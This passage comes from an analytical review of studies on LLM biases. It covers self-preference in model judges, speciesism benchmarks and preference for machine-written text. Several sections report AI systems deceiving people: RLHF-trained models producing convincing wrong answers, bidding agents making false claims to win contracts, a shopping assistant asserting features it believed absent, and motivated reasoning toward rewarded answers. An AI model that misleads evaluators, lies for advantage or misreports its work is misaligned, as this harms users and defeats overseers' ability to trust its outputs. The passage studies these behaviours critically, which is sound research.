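But labels can also have an effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in wording by having each of ten recent models repeatedly choose the 20 most useful story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale, without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that mostly used two neighbouring scores,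 the average gap was 0.003 points.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled selections that a judge had previously rated about equally as either "your own selection" or "another language model". Ratings were 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, regardless of who had made the selection. Six judges raised their ratings for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised ratings for work labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered ratings for work labelled as another model's.

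Chae and colleagues conclude that familiarity mattered little in their setting and that labelling something as the judge's own mattered more. The first conclusion doesn't carry over easily to ordinary answers, because they had removed the wording that would make a text familiar. The second is less surprising than it looks, because a judge told that it picked these ingredients as the most useful has a reason to expect that it would rate them well. In a follow-up with research proposals, the same label raised ratings for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility, so it does not simply make a judge more generous.

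### Where the preference comes from

GPT-4o showed no clear preference when the prompt gave it no identity, and it favoured Gemini when the prompt called it Gemini. These results are evidence against company-specific training, the most obvious explanation for a model favouring its own name. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on text that praised OpenAI's products, intentionally or not, the model should have favoured GPT whatever the prompt said. Company training may still have contributed to the preference that Gemini and DeepSeek kept for their real names when given false ones, and so may public reputation. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, so Claude appeared to favour itself and Gemini appeared biased against itself.

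The idea that models imitate human self-regard fits the identity-swap results better. If a model has learned from human writing to favour whoever "I" refers to, the system prompt only has to supply a name for "I". This would explain why an invented name produces the preference as well as a real one does.

Lehr and colleagues propose a general link between "I" and "good", which describes the same pattern without explaining its origin. Human writing could produce the link, but so could the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers reward helpful and polite answers, and many training examples may present the assistant as competent and well-meaning. A model could learn from them that the assistant in the conversation is good, whatever its name. Because developers all train their models in similar ways, the link would then look like a universal trait even though it didn't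 come from human vanity.

An identity swap on models that have only learned to predict text could separate these two origins. If these models already favoured the name they were given, assistant training would not be necessary to produce the preference. Chen and colleagues tested such models, but only as judges of their own answers. The small Llama model overrated its answers by 25.6 points before assistant training and by 0.2 points afterwards. This suggests assistant training does not create a model's preference for its own answers, although the model may simply have been a worse judge before it.

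The two kinds of self-preference probably have different causes. A model's preference for a name depends on the identity information in the prompt, but a model judging answers can favour its own without that information. Most of this second preference disappears with better controls, and familiar style explains at least part of the rest.

### Favourable associations and false beliefs

A favourable association is not in itself an observer-biased belief. When GPT-4o writes "Gemini" after "war", it makes no claim about Gemini that could be true or false. In one reply, it said that its choices followed common associations and each brand's general image. Similarly, a person who pairs their own name with nicer words in a word game does not necessarily overrate themselves.

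The chatbot ratings come closer, because safety is a fact about the product and the rating changed with the adviser's name. They also show that the effect can be much smaller when the model doesn't have to assign everything good to one name. Other evidence is needed to tell whether a stated rating reflects what a model really believes.

False judgements are clearest in grading tasks that a computer can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether programs would pass certain tests. Looking only at tests the programs had failed, they divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own programs by the rate for unrelated models' programs, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism. Eight judges were clearly above 1, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own programs as those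 of unrelated models. For simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most ratios were close to 1 and only two were clearly above it.

GPT-5's ratio is striking partly because 97% of its verdicts were correct. When a judge makes hardly any mistakes about others' work, a few mistakes about its own can produce a large ratio. GPT-5 may also have repeated its own oversights. A model that overlooks the possibility of an empty list when writing a program may well overlook it again when checking the program. The resulting false belief favours the model, but it comes from a general failure to notice that mistake, and the same judge would also pass anyone else's program that contained it.

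Roytburg and colleagues ran a related check on other tasks, using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, so shared mistakes may not explain everything their main control left over. For programs, a researcher could combine the two lines of work by showing a model one faulty program, attributing it to GPT or Gemini, and varying the name the prompt gives the model. If the verdict changed with the assigned name, neither the quality of the code nor a shared oversight could explain the change.

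### A self that the prompt supplies

Yudkowsky's comparison with the tadpole looks wrong as a prediction about favourable associations in language models. The models tested favoured whatever they identified as themselves, although they had not evolved through tribal politics or anything like it. His argument that self-flattery needs a cause still holds, because the models' training provides plausible causes, but the special selection pressure he described was not necessary.

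The models' preferences are also odd by human standards. Evolved self-regard serves the organism that has it, whereas GPT-4o, under the name Gemini, associated the bad words with GPT. Kingo had no connection to GPT-4o, yet one sentence made it the favourite. The models' associations seem to contain a variable like the "I" that Yudkowsky saw in human goals, except that the prompt can fill it with any name.

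Lehr and colleagues worry that such associations could give more capable models a bias towards their own operation. Their experiments do not show this, since a model can associate a name with good words without trying to keep a system running. If the preference did become a goal, it might also be directed at the wrong system, because a model that protected whatever its prompt called "you" could end up protecting a competitor.

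In everyday use, the identity a model is assigned is usually its real one. On its own website, a company tells its model the model's true name, so a hospital that asks the model to compare medical chatbots could get advice that slightly favours the company's product. The bias then benefits the company, even if nothing in the model tracks which system it really is.

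## Human-centred bias learned from human writing

A language model can learn to put humans at the centre of things from words that speakers use without dispute. English speakers call a plant a weed if it grows where they don't want it, and an insect a pest if it eats what they meant to eat. To predict text, a model has to use these words as people do, so it has to learn what people want from plants and insects.

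Yudkowsky anticipated a small part of this bias in a 2001 footnote about an AI that copies punching back from human literature, but he treats such copying as a sign that the AI is dangerously insensitive to context. In the main text, he asks how a young AI could guess that so many human concepts are about whole persons rather than, say, single neurons. If someone removed some of its memory, the AI would have no reason to think that the attacker meant to injure "the AI" rather than the memory. A language model can instead learn this focus on persons from its training text, because people wrote that text and distinguished persons from everything else throughout it.

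However, a model can learn a human-centred viewpoint without adopting it. The training text also includes zoology textbooks and pamphlets against eating meat, and a model that predicts all of it well can continue any of it. The model would be biased if it defaulted to a human-centred viewpoint when the prompt didn't call for a particular one. Studies of children suggest that people also have more than one way of thinking about animals, and that their surroundings affect which one they use.

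### Children's reasoning about animals

Psychologists long believed that children begin with a human-centred view of living things. The main evidence came from a task Susan Carey published in 1985. She told children that one kind of creature had something unfamiliar inside it, such as an omentum, and asked which others had it too. Four-year-olds who were told this about a human assumed that many animals had one, but those who were told it about a dog generalised much less.

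In 2010 Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin adapted the task for three-year-olds. Boise State Public Radio's *Humans Are Animals, Too* (2016) describes one of their experiments, with 64 urban children aged three or five. A child might hear that people "have andro inside" and then judge whether dogs have it. The five-year-olds generalised more readily from humans to animals than from animals to humans. The three-year-olds generalised equally in both directions, which is hard to explain if children start out human-centred and grow out of it.

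Not everyone acquires the bias. In a later study, Andrea Taverna, Medin and Waxman tested 44 children and adults from an indigenous community in the Chaco forest of Argentina, and neither age group generalised more from humans to other animals than from other animals to humans. *Humans (really) are animals* (Waxman, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014) reports that five-year-olds in rural communities don't favour humans in this way either. City children may know far more about people than about other animals, and so treat facts about people as a better guide. But three-year-olds presumably know even less about animals, so ignorance alone does not explain why the bias appears later.

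Waxman and colleagues suspected that picture books contribute to children's human-centred bias. They taught each of 62 five-year-olds from the Chicago area either that people have something called andro inside them or that dogs do. They then read to each child for three minutes, either from a Berenstain Bears story, in which bears wear clothes and speak English, or from an animal encyclopaedia. Afterwards, pairs of finger puppets disagreed about which other things had andro, and the child decided which puppet was right.

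| Generalisation | After the bear story | After the encyclopaedia |
|---|---|---|
| From people to dogs | 87% | 87% |
| From dogs to people | 25% | 56% |
| From people to other animals | 83% | 87% |
| From dogs to other animals | 54% | 81% |

Groups of about 15 children are too small to support Waxman and colleagues' claims that the books had a dramatic effect and that there was no human-centred pattern after the encyclopaedia. A 31-point gap between the first two rows remained after the encyclopaedia, though it was not statistically significant. A direct test found no significant difference in this gap between the two books (p = 0.15). The result for other animals looks clearer, since children who had learned about dogs generalised almost as far as those who had learned about people.

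The experiment also lacked a control group that heard no book. Urban five-year-olds had shown the human-centred pattern in earlier studies without hearing a bear story first, so the encyclopaedia may have weakened an existing bias while the story had very little effect. That would still suggest culture matters, because three minutes with an encyclopaedia could hardly have made up for years of knowing more about people than about dogs. The children seem to have already had a second way of reasoning, which the encyclopaedia prompted them to use.

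Cultures also differ in how they write about animals. Waxman and colleagues report that children's books by Native American authors rarely if ever show animals in clothes or among human belongings, whereas those by other American authors often do. A model trained mainly on English text from the Internet therefore learns some human viewpoints much more thoroughly than others. The andro task would suit a language model well, because an experimenter could invent a substance that appears in no training text and compare how the model generalises in the two directions.

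### Bias against animals in language models

Most measurements on models concern moral judgements instead. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) study speciesism, or discrimination based on species. Their benchmark has 1,003 first-person statements, including one where the speaker loves a new jacket made of genuine pig skin. More than half are about eating meat, and others are about hunting, fur and leather. Seventeen models from six developers, all from mid-2025 or earlier, classified each statement as speciesist or not, and separately as morally wrong or acceptable.

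On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. Llama 3.3 70B condemned the most, at 53.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the fewest, at 19%. The 86% is weak evidence that the models recognise speciesism, because every statement in the benchmark is speciesist by design, and a model that applied the word to any remark about using animals would score 100%. The 34% is hard to interpret because people disagree about which statements are wrong. Someone who thinks it acceptable to wear leather will find nothing wrong with the jacket, and will score badly even if they believe nothing false about pigs.

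Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models three tests that psychologists had used on people. The first, a questionnaire, measured speciesism on a scale from 1 (least) to 7 (most). The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while American participants had averaged about 3.6. The second test described two sinking boats, only one of which could be rescued. The models put humans first much more than people did, and nearly always saved one human over 100 dogs or pigs. This preference is weaker in children aged five to nine than in adults, so people may partly learn it too.

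In the third test, a human and a chimpanzee were both dying and there was medicine for only one. People favoured the human regardless of mental capacity. All seven models were indifferent when the description gave both the same mental capacity, and five preferred to save the chimpanzee when it had more. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models weigh mental capacity rather than species, and that they favoured humans when the choice involved boats because they assume humans have more of it.

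This would reconcile the results, but so would a simpler explanation. The medicine test drew attention to mental capacity by describing it, and the models may have relied on whatever the description stressed. An experimenter could check this by describing the human and the chimpanzee as differing in something irrelevant, such as eye colour. The questionnaires may also have been in the training data, in which case the models could have learned which answers sound enlightened.

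### A mistaken belief or a moral view

Many ethicists defend giving humans priority. A person usually has a longer life ahead than a pig does, and other people may depend on that person. One can also argue that people owe special duties to one another. None of these reasons requires a false belief about pigs. A model that saves the human from the sinking boat may therefore hold, or only repeat, a contestable moral view without getting any facts wrong.

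*Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) reports that the text used to train language models reflects a tendency to deny that animals have minds, and warns that models could spread false claims about what animals can do. People may have a motive for such beliefs, since eating an animal is more comfortable if they think it has no mind. A model doesn't eat animals, so it lacks this motive. If it underrated the minds of pigs, its bias would be human-centred rather than self-serving, because it would be repeating a belief that was convenient for the people who wrote its training text.

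Recent models show less sign of this bias in what they state outright. When Jotautaitė and colleagues gave four models 15 common stereotypes about animals, some of which denied them minds or abilities, the models objected in 60.3% of replies and discussed both sides in 38.3%. Only GPT-3.5 endorsed any of the stereotypes. A balanced reply to a false claim is still a mild distortion, but the researchers think the problem lies in how models evaluate the treatment of animals, not in what they know.

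A defence of human priority doesn't cover every result. The same four models continued sentences about killing, processing or eating various animals. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, they went along with the sentence or didn't object in 59.4% of replies. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused in 95%. They also offered justifications for violence in 19.4% of replies about the farmed animals and 0.6% of those about the others. Human priority cannot explain the difference, since none of these animals is human, and mental capacity could explain it only if pigs had far less of it than dogs. The simplest explanation is that the models follow Western custom about which animals people eat. That standard is more strictly human-centred than saving the human first, because it makes how much an animal matters depend on what people use it for.

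It is uncertain how much of this bias comes from the training text. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect both the text and the later training on human preferences, but did not separate their effects. A refusal to discuss eating dogs seems to come from the later stage, when developers teach a model what to decline. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) points out that this training targets content harmful to humans, so it is not surprising that OpenAI's models did not reject speciesist practices. When a prompt opposed speciesism, GPT-4 gave the non-speciesist answer more often than the speciesist one. Much like the children's encyclopaedia, the prompt drew out a viewpoint the model could already express but did not use by default.

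Newer benchmarks are better suited to finding that default. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses ANIMA, a set of 26 questions covering 13 ethical dimensions. According to *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), some ANIMA prompts are neutral requests that have consequences for animals. The same paper describes another benchmark, MANTA, which scores whether a model raises animal welfare unasked and then keeps its position through three rounds of pressure. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) describes a version of ANIMA that offers two answers, which mention animal welfare in similar words but reach opposite conclusions, so familiarity with the vocabulary does not help a model choose the right one. All of these benchmarks still measure moral positions, and would not reveal whether a model underestimates what a pig can feel.

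### A preference for machine-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *AI–AI bias* that models favoured model-written text over human writing. This is the opposite of what might be expected if models simply took the side of humans. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same five models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, seeing each pair of texts in both orders and without being told who had written them.

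Machine-written text might be better, so Laurito and colleagues also asked 13 research assistants to choose between the human and machine versions, with about six people judging each type of text. They counted a preference as bias only if models chose the machine's version more often than these people did.

| Text | Machine author | People choosing the machine's version | Models choosing the machine's version |
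|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Product descriptions | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for abstracts and small or absent for films. There were too few human judges for the smaller gaps to mean much. The people could also answer that they had no preference, which makes the percentages harder to compare. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al* that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, so bad human writing seems an unlikely explanation for the product gap. But the comparison shows only that people and models have different tastes in advertisements, not whose taste is a better guide to the product.

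The preference is also not specific to the model's own work. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data by comparing how often each model chose its own text with how often it would be expected to, given that text's popularity with all five models and the model's general preference for machine-written text. The extra preference for a model's own text averaged 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The data would very probably have revealed an extra preference of 5 points. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time.

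Familiar style could explain this preference, as it could for models that grade their own answers. Żatuchin cites earlier work in which judges gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, regardless of who wrote it. If so, a person who wrote in the same smooth style would also benefit, and the models would be discriminating against unfamiliar prose rather than against humans.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models asked for advice on investments, study, careers and start-ups usually ranked AI first when they mentioned it. The models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for closely matched non-AI jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%. Salaries are a matter of fact, so this is a distorted belief and not just a preference. The models could have absorbed it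 from people's enthusiastic writing about AI careers, so it doesn't necessarily show partiality towards machines.

### Both biases in one model

A single model could have both biases. Saving a human before a hundred pigs is a judgement about whose life matters, whereas choosing the machine-written advertisement is a judgement about a product, influenced by the advertisement's wording. A model could put human interests first in every moral dilemma and still, without any hostility, cause human sellers to lose customers.

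An experiment on literary style suggests that self-centred and human-centred biases can push a model's judgement of the same text in opposite directions. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and models judged which of two texts better matched a given style. Without labels, models chose the AI's text 49.4% of the time, which is close to chance. The experimenters then compared choices under true labels with choices under swapped ones. Both people and models favoured whichever text was labelled as human, but the effect was 34.3 percentage points in models and 13.7 in people. Describing the author as "an award-winning AI" did not remove the pattern.

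The models may have learned this preference for human authorship from people, who often write about machine-made literature with disdain. If so, the models favour human authorship more strongly than people do. As with the names in the identity-swap experiments, changing a word in the prompt changed the models' judgements of the same work.

A preference for machine style and a preference for the human label could therefore offset each other when the labels are true. Suppose a model chooses machine-written product descriptions 70% of the time without labels, and that labels shift its choices by 34 points in total, 17 in each direction. With true labels, it would choose the machine's version 53% of the time and look almost impartial. With swapped labels, it would choose the machine's version 87% of the time. The literary experiment can't confirm this, because its models had no preference for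 machine style. Laurito and colleagues' product descriptions would make a better test if each appeared once with its true label, once with a false one and once with none.

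## Competition and persuasion in the training of AI systems

Yudkowsky thought nobody would accidentally recreate the conditions that made people flatter themselves. Two of those conditions were social competition and the possibility of lying, and some current methods of training language models come close to recreating both. Developers often train a model to give answers that people rate highly, so the model can score better by persuading the rater, whether or not its answer is true.

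### Judges who can be persuaded

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model that developers have trained to imitate people's ratings. For some tasks, developers can use an automatic check instead, such as running a program to see whether it works.

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and a judge approves 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so its approval rate is 55%. If the model learned to answer 70% of the questions correctly, its approval rate would rise to 61%. If it learned only to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge approved 60% of them, its approval rate would rise to 65%. Training on approval would therefore favour the second change, whereas an automatic check for correctness would reward only the first.

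*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in two small models that are now old. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available, because human evaluators also tended to rely on a few simple tests. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

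| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | Wrong outputs people accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the answers improved, and the remaining wrong ones misled people far less often. That comparison is good evidence that the flawed score, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

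The trained models produced more convincing errors, but the experiment doesn't show that they knew the answers were wrong. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. A model could learn to write programs like the trained model's without representing anyone's beliefs, including its own.

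Approval can also reward flattery of the listener. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier work in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Yudkowsky's would-be chief gains by overrating himself because the tribe is choosing a chief, but someone rating a chatbot's opinion of their business plan is more likely to reward praise for the plan than praise for the chatbot. Approval training therefore gives a model an audience to persuade, but it most directly pushes the model towards beliefs that favour that audience.

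### Competition for customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) added competition. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people with different biographies, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning version and the reasoning behind it. A second method also taught it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the source material for false or misleading claims.

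| Model and task | Misleading messages before training | After imitating winners | After also predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

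Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, though the numbers are often small. The largest increase, which El and Zou report as 188.6%, was from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 15, but its trained versions won at most 50.5% of contests against the original, so the extra falsehoods brought almost no advantage. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by traits such as age and income instead of with biographies, election disinformation did not increase on average.

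In their summary, El and Zou set a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. Still, the gain in persuasiveness seems real, since people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Developers choose which models to keep, so this resembles breeding more than natural selection. But developers who choose models by popularity will tend to select for persuasiveness. The experiment therefore includes a form of competition and leaves room for false statements, although the competitors in training were two drafts by the same model. It gives the model much less opportunity to favour itself. A false claim that a watch case is made of silicone promotes the watch case rather than the model. The campaign statements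 use "I", but the word refers to a different candidate each time, so a model gains no lasting reason to overrate any particular speaker.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to the candidates for chief. It had models compete for contracts by describing their own abilities. Each bidder had a private profile of its real skills, costs and limits. GPT-4o played the client and saw only the bids, while a separate auditor also saw the profiles. The six bidders included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, which are much newer than the models El and Zou tested, though the study is not a replication of theirs.

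Even when the instructions did not mention deception, the bidders made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions. Ying and colleagues then let the bidders review a session and rewrite their instructions. Where the rules permitted deception, Qwen3-Max-Preview's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more falsehoods.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experimental design can't establish that. They revised the model's instructions only once, left its weights unchanged, and had no population in which honest and dishonest types could spread or die out. Most sessions also contained false claims before any revision, so the revision mainly refined behaviour that was already present.

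The bidders' only goal was to win, which makes it harder to tell whether the experiment measured the model's dishonesty or that of the character it was playing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier simulation, in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and concealed it. A model can continue a dishonest character's story without intending to deceive anyone. The objection matters less for training, because rewarding the character's successful lies will make such lies more likely, whatever first prompted them.

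Other simulated markets suggest that whether an AI agent lies depends on the market's rules as well as the model. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put sellers under financial pressure. When the pressure came from higher fees or debt, adding warrants, a form of guarantee, to reputation scores brought deception close to zero. In a price war, deception was about as high as in a market with reputation scores alone. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also reports strategic deception in bargaining agents and warns of the risk when companies train agents to maximise financial gain.

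### False claims without false beliefs

A model can win by lying without deceiving itself. In the earlier illustration, speakers who believed their own false claims did better than liars only when listeners could detect lying. Simulated customers see only text, so a model gains nothing extra by believing its own pitch.

A model may also lose nothing by believing its own false claims. A hunter who overrates himself may be hurt, but a model that comes to believe the case is silicone never has to use it. A lie and an honest mistake earn the same score if they produce the same words, so training could produce either one. Which one develops may depend on which takes the easier change to the network, so researchers have to measure the model's beliefs separately from its claims.

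Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did this with a simulated shopping assistant. The user wanted a certain feature, and the assistant's private information about the cheapest product confirmed the feature, ruled it out, or left it unknown. Before training for immediate user satisfaction, Llama 3 8B claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it was absent and 20.9% of cases where its presence was unknown. After training, the figures were 67.9% and 84.5%.

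To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues gave it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes also scores 0, but its correlation is negative.

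Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that each of five products has the feature and 10% sure that each of another five does. If it claims the feature for only the first five, the index is 0. If it claims the feature for nine of the ten, the correlation falls to one third and the index rises to 0.67. But if it has come to believe its claims and is 90% sure of all nine, the index is 0 again. Self-deception would therefore keep the index low while making the beliefs less accurate.

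After training, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. Its multiple-choice answers are an imperfect guide to its beliefs, since they are also outputs of the model, but the result fits indifference to the truth much better than self-deception. True but misleading statements also harmed users' choices, nearly twice as much after training as before.

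The same problem affects a stronger claim by Ying and colleagues, who report that some of their bidders denied their own dishonesty and call this self-deception. A liar would also deny being dishonest, so the denial can't be distinguished from another lie without a separate estimate of what the bidder believed.

### Confidence in winning a debate

The clearest evidence of inflated self-assessment comes from an experiment that involved no training. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, debate six policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning as a "bet" from 0 to 100. Since only one side can win, the bets should average 50%.

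| Debate | Confidence after opening | Confidence after closing |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Two copies, each able to see the other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Models that had just read that their chance of winning was 50% bet 50 on average, so they seem to have treated their bets as probabilities, although a bet need not equal a probability and no money was at stake. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the debates between different models. This could justify confidence on that side, but the other side should then have been equally pessimistic.

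Moore and Healy's theory could explain some of the confidence after the opening speech, when a debater has seen only its own speech. It explains the later increase less well, because confidence moves further from 50% even as the evidence becomes more balanced. A debater's own speeches make up two of the three it has seen after the rebuttal, and three of the five after the closing.

A one-sided search for reasons is a better candidate explanation. Soldà and colleagues' participants rated themselves more highly after writing an essay in their own favour, and a debating model likewise has its own arguments in front of it when it bets. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider explicitly how the opponent could win, the models' confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1% over the debate.

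Opening bets were no higher when the opponent could see them, which is some evidence against deliberate bluffing. However, the models were trying to persuade a judge in every condition, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of trying to persuade. An experimenter could measure that effect by having a third copy of the model read the same speeches and forecast the winner without taking part.

Prasad and Nguyen list many possible causes of the models' overconfidence, including Johnson and Fowler's theory that overconfidence helps competitors. That theory requires overconfident competitors to win prizes and multiply, and the models went through no such process. They may just have copied how people talk about their chances. College debaters in an earlier study estimated their chances at 65% on average, almost the same as the models that debated their own copies. The match is weak evidence,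 because the humans' estimates varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 points against 15. But a model that had learned the typical answer rather than the whole range would produce a similar average with less variation.

Training on human preferences is another plausible source of this confidence. Prasad and Nguyen cite studies in which such training made models express more certainty, even when they were wrong. The training may have favoured a confident manner in ordinary conversation, which the models then carried into debate. Running the same debates with models trained only to predict text would help to separate this effect from the copying of human writing.

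Debate can also correct models' mistakes. *CRAwDAD* (2025) found 577 cases in which a second model corrected a wrong answer that the first had given with more than 90% confidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reaches the conclusion in its title. More persuasive speakers can help a judge when each faces an opponent with a reason to expose mistakes, but the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment did not have this safeguard.

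Confidence remains a poor guide to accuracy, however. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of the model Ministral debated hard arithmetic problems and reported 98.1% confidence while getting 14.4% of the answers right. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with being correct. These results concern confidence in an answer, which the debaters may share, not beating a rival. Such overconfidence also isn't inevitable. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards debaters for stating confidence that matches their accuracy, so competition can coexist with a score that penalizes overconfidence.

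### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

Training can distort a model's reasoning even when the model has no rival to beat or audience to persuade. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to write out its reasoning before it answered. In four settings, the model was rewarded only for recommending a particular kind of option: the safer choice, the riskier choice, the earlier payoff or the later payoff. In a fifth, another copy of the model awarded points for complying with harmful requests.

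Howe and Carroll then gave the trained models a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite of what training had rewarded. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed these principles less and less, though they seldom rejected them openly. In one case, the principles required the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the smaller immediate reward, partly because the user might not need the larger one in a year.

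Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored how genuine the reasoning was, and its scores showed more motivated reasoning as training went on. One of the researchers independently scored 50 examples on a five-point scale, and 46 of those scores were within one point of Gemini's. The main prompt encouraged motivated reasoning, because in four of the settings it told the model to give the answer it believed correct before working through the principles. With a stricter prompt, the models complied more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased. The experiment used one small model and a single run for each setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

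The rewards in four of these settings could be checked perfectly, which shows that a checkable score protects against distortion only if it checks for truth. A computer can easily verify that a model recommended the risky option, but not whether its reasons were good. The score depended on the format of the reasoning but not its content, so a model could fit its reasoning to its answer without being penalised.

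Models found excuses for whichever behaviour had been rewarded, whether caution or risk-taking. The bias would favour the model itself only if the rewarded conclusion were about the model. This could happen even to a coding agent with no competitor and no face, if its developer never ran the code and rewarded the agent whenever its final report described the work as successful.

Howe and Carroll distinguish a model that "says what it thinks" from one that "thinks what it wants to think". The second could be entirely sincere, in which case it would resemble human self-deception more than a sales pitch does. But they did not measure the models' beliefs separately from their written reasoning. The models' choices between safe and risky options also often had no single right answer, so the distortion was mainly in how the models interpreted their instructions.

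The models might have learned motivated reasoning from human writing, which is full of it, but *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It repeated four studies of political reasoning on models with no assigned personality, and the models did not appear to reproduce the human pattern. Political opinion is a different subject from gambles and payoffs, but the result makes the reward a more likely cause of what Howe and Carroll saw than imitation alone.

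### Acting and explaining

Howe and Carroll's models learned what to recommend from the reward and then had to explain it by other standards. In *The Computational Case for Hypocrisy*, Kulkarni, a software engineer, argues that it may be efficient for minds in general to separate deciding from explaining. He starts from the idea that the conscious self works like a press secretary, who explains decisions that others have already made. He recalls his wife catching him with chocolate cake while he was on a low-carbohydrate diet. He told her that he needed the sugar because he was going for a run, but he had not known about the run until he said it.

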